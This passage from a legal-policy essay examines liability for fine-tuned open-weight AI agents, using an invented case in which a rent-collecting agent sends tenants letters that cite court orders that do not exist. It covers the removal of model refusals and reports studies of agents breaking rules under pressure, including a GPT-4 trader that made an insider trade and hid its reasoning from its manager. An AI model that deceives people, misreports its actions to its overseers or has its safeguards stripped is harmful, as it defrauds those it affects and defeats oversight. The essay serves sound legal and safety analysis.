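Some American proposals are based on what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a product liability bill for state legislatures. It would assess a model's abilities "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". This is better than counting operations, but it could still miss fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals. The original rent model could already write a false letter, and the fine-tuning only made it less likely to refuse.

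### Removing, weakening and improving safeguards

Someone who removes a model's refusals on purpose may use much the same methods as someone who weakens them by accident or tries to improve them. There are good reasons for the law to treat these people differently.

A tenants' charity might fine-tune the rent model to follow housing law and refuse more kinds of fraud. Heavy duties could discourage it from publishing the result. The computing-power test could make the charity a provider if it did a lot of careful retraining, while someone who deleted the refusals in an afternoon would not become one. Hacker and Holweg would usually treat a change as insubstantial if it reduced several risks and increased only one, provided the reduced risks were the ones most relevant to the model's purpose. The charity would still have to test its version, because a model trained to refuse fraud may get worse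 at something else.

When modifiers weaken a model's safeguards by accident, their duty needs to be easy enough that they will carry it out. They could run the developer's published tests on the new version before posting it, and put the results on the download page alongside the developer's original ones. If the refusals had weakened, they could add some of the developer's safety examples to the training data and train again. Someone who kept the new version private wouldn't need to publish anything, but would still be responsible for how they used it.

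### A ban on deliberate removal

A ban on deliberate removal might resemble American law on vehicle emissions. The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls after the vehicle is sold to its final buyer. It also forbids making, selling or installing parts when a principal effect is to defeat those controls, if the person knows or should know that the parts are meant for that use. A mechanic may remove a device to repair it, but must put it back or replace it.

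A similar law could forbid anyone from publishing a model after knowingly removing its safeguards against serious crimes. It could also cover tools made mainly to remove such safeguards. The modifier in the rent case wouldn't break this law, because it didn't know that the refusals had weakened. The rule on parts is the closest parallel, because a person who publishes an altered model supplies everyone who downloads it, much as a company that sells defeat devices helps many drivers to pollute.

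Vehicles have to meet an emissions standard before anyone sells them, so removing their emissions controls undoes something the law required. No general law requires models to refuse harmful requests, though, and developers lawfully publish "base" models with little or no safety training. It would be odd to punish someone for publishing what the developer could have published itself. A ban on removing safeguards would make more sense if the law also required them at release.

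An inspector can see that a catalytic converter is missing, but a model's tendency to refuse requests isn't a separate part, and almost any fine-tuning could affect it slightly. The law would have to require a measured loss, such as a drop in refusals from 95% of the requests in a public test to less than 50%, as well as proof that the modifier intended it. The word "uncensored" in a model's name might prove intent, but people would soon choose other names.

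People can also have legitimate reasons to remove refusals. OpenAI removed them from gpt-oss to find out how dangerous the model could become, and Pattison and colleagues found that models often refuse to help people get around unjust rules. A ban on removing refusals would need at least an exception for research, and in the United States it might face a First Amendment challenge.

Enforcement would also be harder, because police can stop a truck and trace its owner, but the person who uploads an altered model may be anonymous and in another country. A narrow ban could still be useful, mainly because it would give hosts a clear legal reason to remove such models.

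### Licence terms several copies later

A developer can use its licence to forbid certain uses or changes, but the terms may not bind someone who gets the model from a third party, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. The property firm downloaded the model from the modifier's page and may never have seen the developer's terms.

Copyright binds more people, because the owner of a protected work can sue a stranger who copies it without permission. But American copyright law requires a human author, and an automated process produces a model's weights. It is therefore uncertain whether the developer has any copyright in the weights to enforce.

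The licence terms can also get lost when a model is copied, because the model works without them and whoever uploads the copy writes the page that describes it. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the licence and mark the files they changed, but not to preserve the model's refusals.

People may also ignore terms they know about. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. If a company as large as Meta can't enforce a prominent term, a small developer is unlikely to do better.

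In Europe, a developer that uses a strict licence could also lose its open-source exemption under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, an exempt developer must let anyone modify the model freely. The licence may still include proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, and may require people to redistribute the model under comparable terms. A ban on using the model for fraud would probably be acceptable, but a ban on removing its refusals might not be, because it restricts modification rather than use.

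Even a binding licence would give the tenants little protection, because the developer would normally be the one to enforce it and might not bother over a small modifier's honest mistake.

### What hosts can do

When a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the Commission's guidelines treat the developer, not the company running the repository, as the provider. The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts a lighter duty. They must let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about it and don't act quickly.

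A host would struggle to apply this to the rent model, because the file contained no illegal letter and the model could write lawful ones. Hacker and Holweg propose extending platform duties to AI hosts more explicitly, including some moderation, public reporting, and ways for people to flag harmful models.

Hugging Face seems to tolerate many models without safeguards. Casper found about 7,000 of them, and Özcan and colleagues put the site's text-generation models at more than 200,000 in July 2025. The share would be around 3%, though the two counts may cover different kinds of model. A simple search could find the models without safeguards, so their makers apparently saw little need to hide what they had done.

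Hugging Face has sometimes acted against individual models. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, but by then other people had copies. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned the model on posts from an internet forum notorious for racist abuse.

Delisting can still prevent many downloads if the host acts quickly. Suppose people would download an altered model 100 times a month for two years, or 2,400 times in all. Removing it after four months would prevent 2,000 of those downloads, while removing it after a year would prevent only 1,200. These figures assume that nobody uploads the model again under another name. Like a ban, delisting mainly protects users such as the property firm, who wouldn't go looking for a missing model.

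Uploaders often name the model they started from, so a host could also send the same harmful requests to both versions and publish the results on the download page. The property firm might then have read, next to the words "more assertive", that the new version refused 40% of requests for help with fraud, compared with 95% for the original. If each check cost $10, testing 200,000 models would cost $2 million, which a large company could afford but a volunteer site couldn't.

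A host could also make people log in before they download a model. It could then show them the licence and would have a list of people to warn if something went wrong. The Commission allows reasonable user verification even for models that claim the open-source exemption. People who got their copies elsewhere might not see the licence or receive the warnings.

### The modifier and the host in the rent case

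The strongest complaint against the modifier is that it carelessly published a model for writing business letters without checking whether the model would still refuse to write dishonest ones. If a few hours of testing would have revealed the problem, the burden of testing was small compared with the likely harm. American tenants would still face the rule that limits negligence claims for purely financial loss, as they would if they sued the developer.

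A host may have no particular reason to suspect a modified model until somebody complains. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions from its autocomplete feature and had to take reasonable steps once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg, who describe the judgment, expect courts to apply a similar standard to companies that modify generative models or make them publicly accessible.

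If a German court applied that reasoning to the host, a vague complaint about a rude letter might not be enough. But if the developer sent the host the tenant's letter and tests showing that the modified copy often invented court orders, the host would have good reason to add a warning or remove the model while it investigated. The modifier would have to repair or withdraw the model.

Google could correct its suggestions for everyone because it ran the feature itself, but the host can only stop further downloads. The property firm already has its copy, so the agent will keep writing to tenants until someone at the firm switches it off.

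## Can deployers and users carry the duty?

The property firm has more control over its copy of the model than anyone else, because it chose the model, the task and the tools and decided whether anyone would read the letters. The tenants can also easily find the firm, because its name is on the letters, but they may never learn who modified the model.

The firm is the deployer, and the employee who told the agent to collect the rent is the user. The employee would be easy to blame if they had asked for invented court orders, but they gave an ordinary instruction, so most of the responsibility would have to fall on the firm.

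### Lawfulness depends on facts outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people are using it. Their main example is a phishing email, which might only mention a project's urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so a developer could make the model refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails.

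Training a model to tell the truth wouldn't prevent its misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as software that scans incoming email, belong outside the model.

Similarly, safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

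Whether a letter is lawful often depends on context too. A landlord may tell a tenant that a court has ordered an eviction if that is true, and the evidence is in the landlord's files. A model that refused to mention eviction would be useless to landlords with court orders.

But the model's own disposition still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their point applies less strongly to accidents. The rent agent invented a court order even though it could read the tenants' accounts and so had much of the context it needed. A better model might not have invented one. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues in reply that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, which seems right for the rent letters.

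The law of war also mostly regulates how people use a weapon rather than how they design it. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues note that the International Court of Justice judged the legality of nuclear weapons mainly by the context of their use. Biological weapons are an exception because nobody can use them in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The report suggests that design rules for AI weapons make most sense where rules on use can't ensure that a state obeys the law, perhaps because the state can't supervise the weapon closely. By the same reasoning, an AI agent can use a less reliable model if a person reads its letters before they are sent than if it sends them unchecked.

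### What a deployer would have to do

A deployer would first have to choose a suitable model. Okamoto and colleagues call this a governance decision, because the models in their toner-buying study differed so much in how well they complied. The deployer couldn't choose based on published benchmark scores, so it would have to run its own test.

A deployer should test the exact copy it plans to use, with the same instructions and tools. The property firm could have invented 200 tenant accounts, none with a court order, and read what the agent wrote to them. Some tests should put the agent under pressure. In the toner study, compliance fell sharply when a manager authorised an exception, when the board had a policy of cutting costs, or when the agent was told that another agent had escaped a fine. Company instructions to comply reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

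The firm would also have to give the agent the current housing rules for the places where its tenants live. It might do better to leave out the size of any fine, since mentioning one made some models less compliant.

Limiting what the agent can do may be the most reliable precaution. The agent could draft letters but not send them. Or it could send ordinary reminders, while simple software held back any letter containing words such as "court", "bailiff" or "eviction" until an employee had checked the file. Fine-tuning the model wouldn't weaken that software, though a threat that avoided those words could get past it.

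Reading a sample of letters would catch a common fault but probably miss a rare one. If one letter in 20 contained a false threat, an employee who read 60 random letters would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 6%.

Finally, the firm should keep the letters, the instructions, the exact version of the model and any reasoning the agent wrote down. Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 violations and found that in 96% of them the agent mentioned the rule it was breaking in its stated reasoning. A firm could therefore catch many violations by searching these records, provided it had given the agent the rule. Depending on the model, the agent never mentioned the rule in 1.6% to 7.4% of violations. This share was highest for Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which were among the four most compliant models, so a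 firm would need to check both how often a model complies and how often it mentions the rules it breaks.

### How strict should the liability be?

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could treat using an agent that isn't law-following as careless in itself. They think existing law may already do this to some extent, since an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone with known dangerous tendencies. The property firm would reply that it knew of no such tendency in its agent.

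It might also say that other firms don't read their agents' letters, which could be an effective defence. According to the workshop report, jurors deciding whether someone was careless give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to how much it costs or how well it works. Careless habits may be common while firms are still learning to use agents.

The law could also hold the deployer liable for the agent's wrongs even if the deployer took care, much as it holds employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work (*respondeat superior*). This would help the tenants a good deal, because fraud normally requires that a person lied knowingly or recklessly, and nobody at the firm did. If the law treated the agent's lie as it would an employee's, the tenants would only need to show that the agent lied to get their money while working for the firm.

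If the tenants had to sue the firm in negligence, the rule against claims for purely financial loss might hinder them less than in a claim against the developer, because they may have a lease with the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest extending a deployer's negligence liability to financial loss when its agent acts unlawfully.

### People who run a model for themselves

Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both its deployer and its user. For example, a woman might download the rent model to recover a $900 deposit from a builder, and the agent might falsely tell the builder that she has already won a court case. She has no legal department and can't reasonably build a test with 200 invented accounts.

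Someone who runs a model at home and sends only a few messages could have a much simpler duty. She can read each message before it goes out, and she would be liable if she carelessly let a false one through. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law regulates driving both beforehand, through licences, and afterwards, through liability. Licensing everyone who runs a model at home would be a heavy burden for so few messages, so liability afterwards seems more suitable.

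If she used an online service to run the model, the service could also watch for misuse, but nobody can monitor the copy on her own computer. Narayanan and Kapoor want to require anyone who runs an open or closed model for others to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They argue that this is easier than training a model to refuse, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, whereas a model has to accept or refuse each request as it arrives.

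### Deployers who can't pay

Liability gives a firm with few assets little reason to be careful. In an invented example, a firm worth $100,000 runs an agent that has a 5% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, and a precaution costing $20,000 would prevent it. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only 5% of $100,000, or $5,000, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

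Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $2 million would charge at least $100,000 a year, or very little if the firm took the precaution. The firm would therefore spend the $20,000 on the precaution. If the precaution failed, the insurer would pay the victims.

This depends on whether the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. Participants at the 2025 workshop disagreed about whether liability would work in practice. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some expected that rules adapted from employers' or corporate liability would give private companies adequate incentives. They added that markets and existing law would constrain these companies anyway.

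Sceptics point out that many developers and deployers already have insurance against claims by outsiders. Liability will make those companies safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or help customers reduce it. Insurers have tried something similar with cybersecurity, but it doesn't seem to have improved security practices much. Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, but it isn't yet clear whether they can collect the data they need.

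Open weights would make the insurer's job harder. Thousands of customers might run the same closed model, which gives an insurer a common record of claims. A fine-tuned copy of an open model may be used by only one firm, so the insurer would have to rely on tests of that copy. The insurer could still ask easier questions, such as whether the agent can send letters without approval. Compulsory insurance seems worth trying for firms whose agents demand money or make payments, and the insurer's requirements would probably matter more than the premium.

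### When the deployer is a government

Liability is weakest against governments. Immunity rules block many lawsuits against a state and its officials, governments often pay damages on an official's behalf, and a president can pardon federal crimes. Few workshop participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents even less than its human officials, who may fear prison, disgrace or an unpleasant congressional hearing.

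O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm by its lawless AI agents and remove the immunities that would block such claims. But they rely mainly on testing the agents before a government deploys them. If an agency runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the model could pass the test and the agency could then fine-tune its refusals away, and no outside company would see the change. An independent tester would need continuing access to the copies in use.

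### When the agent behaves worse than its principal

An AI agent might carry out a firm's harmless instruction by committing fraud. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues say it could be unjust to hold the principal, here the firm, fully responsible in such cases, and they give this as one reason not to rely on liability alone.

The law can lessen the injustice by separating compensation from punishment. Paying for the harm done by a dishonest employee doesn't make an employer a criminal. Similarly, the property firm could repay the tenants without anyone there being guilty of fraud. It seems fair for the firm to bear the loss, since it saved money by using the agent and the tenants did nothing wrong. Punishment should depend on what people at the firm knew. If a manager read the first complaint and left the agent running because the rent was coming in, a fine or a prosecution would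 be much easier to justify.

### Harm that nobody notices

Some tenants will believe the letter, pay and never complain. If 100 tenants each lose $1,000 and only ten complain, a firm that fully compensates those ten pays $10,000 for $100,000 of harm. A court could in theory award ten times the loss to each person who sued, but nobody would know the right multiple.

The deployer may not notice either. Okamoto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure to perform, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning when reporting to its manager. A firm that only asked its agent for a weekly summary could miss similar conduct.

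O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law might impose civil penalties when an agent breaks a legal duty, even if it causes no harm. An inspector could then ask a property firm for its records or run test cases on its agent, much as a food inspector visits a restaurant before anyone falls ill. Inspections would work for businesses with an address and a trade to regulate, but they would be intrusive and usually impractical for people using models at home.

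### Banning possession

A ban on knowingly possessing an agent that isn't law-following would apply before the agent did anything. O'Keefe and colleagues include such a ban among their sample rules but leave its exceptions blank. They suggest that possessing an agent could mean possessing its weights.

The nearest existing rule is in a British law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026. The Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The tool can be a program, a file or a service. In late August 2026, the government's legislation website still listed the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

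Under the act, people accused of possessing a tool can escape conviction by proving that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. So can people who received it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover investigating crime and the work of the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom. Internet companies that unknowingly store a tool for a user must remove it promptly once they know.

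According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence won't criminalise AI developers. It targets offenders who adapt general models, for example by training them on large amounts of abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child. The act also lets a minister permit organisations to possess these tools for purposes such as testing.

This approach suits tools whose only purpose is always illegal. Narayanan and Kapoor list AI-generated child abuse images among their exceptions, because the content is harmful however it is used. An agent that isn't law-following is much harder to define, because it might write 1,000 lawful letters for every fraudulent one. Even the most compliant model in the toner study sometimes chose an uncertified supplier. Under a strict definition, almost anyone who has a model and has read its test results could be committing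 a crime.

The ban could also stop the research that makes models safer. To study the damage from harmless fine-tuning, for example, Cao and colleagues had to knowingly keep models with weakened refusals. An exception limited to organisations with a minister's permission would exclude most students and small laboratories. Enforcing the ban at home would mean searching private computers for files that look much like lawful ones.

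A narrower offence, closer to the British one, could cover agents that somebody has deliberately adapted for fraud. The modifier in the rent case wouldn't be guilty, because it adapted the model to write business letters. The firm wouldn't be either, because it had no reason to suspect anything when it downloaded the model. The offence would mainly help the police charge a gang caught with such an agent before the gang had found any victims.

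### Checks that don't depend on the model

Others can make an unlawful agent less useful by refusing to deal with it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving agents digital identifiers that show they have reached a minimum score on tests of law-following. A government could instruct its own agents to deal only with agents that have such an identifier. A bank might require one before accepting an agent's payment instructions.

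An identifier for an open-weight model would have to apply to a particular copy, because the original's test results are weak evidence of how a fine-tuned version behaves. Anyone dealing with an agent would also need proof that it was running the identified copy, since a dishonest operator could show one model's identifier while using another. An agent on a private machine could run without an identifier, but it couldn't do business with anyone who required one. Identifiers wouldn't protect the tenants, who read their email without checking what wrote it.

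Cloud companies rent out the computers on which many agents run. A law could require them to identify their customers, pass on complaints and cut off a customer who kept running an unlawful agent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI hardware is easier to govern than most other inputs to AI, because authorities can detect and count the chips, deny people access to them, and deal with only a few suppliers. But duties on cloud companies don't reach a model on a private machine. The property firm runs its copy on its own chip, so no cloud company can cut it off.

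Controls built into the chip could in principle work there too. The article compares them to the iPhone hardware that lets Apple decide which apps people can install. A chip might block any agent that lacks a certificate. Chips that people already own would lack this control, and whoever issued the certificates would have a worrying amount of power over what people could run. In the article's more modest example, Congress could require the government to run its agents only on such chips.

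Voiding contracts is a remedy that works wherever the model runs. Under American contract law, a person can generally cancel an agreement if the other side got their consent through a false statement that was either fraudulent or important, and the person was justified in believing it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a similar rule for disadvantageous contracts that a lawless agent persuades someone to sign. If a tenant had agreed to a harsh repayment plan because of the invented court order, a court could cancel the plan without finding out which model wrote the letter.

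The remedy has limits. If the plan were cancelled, the tenant would still owe any rent that was really due. A tenant who borrowed from a bank to pay the firm would still owe the bank, because the bank hadn't lied. The tenant who moved out could ask a court to restore the lease, but by then somebody else might be living in the flat.

### The property firm's position

If the law made deployers answer for their agents as employers do for employees, the tenants would have a fairly simple claim. They would need to prove that the letters were false, that the agent sent them for the firm, and that they lost money as a result. They wouldn't need to trace the model to its developer or explain how fine-tuning had changed it.

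Such a rule would also be reasonable for the firm. If 40 tenants lost $1,500 each, it would owe them $60,000. Reading 200 test letters might have taken an employee a day or two, and holding back every letter that mentioned a court would have cost very little. The firm only had to notice that the letters mentioned court orders that weren't in its files, which it could do without understanding why the model produced false statements.

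The firm would learn of the problem when the first tenant complained. From then on, it could be covered by a rule against knowingly using an agent that isn't law-following, and it could face punishment beyond compensation. It would need to stop the agent that day, keep the records, and write to everyone who had received a letter, including tenants who had paid without complaining.

If the deployer had instead been an individual landlord with no savings, running the agent at home, the tenants could have won the same judgment but collected almost nothing, unless the law had required the landlord to carry insurance.
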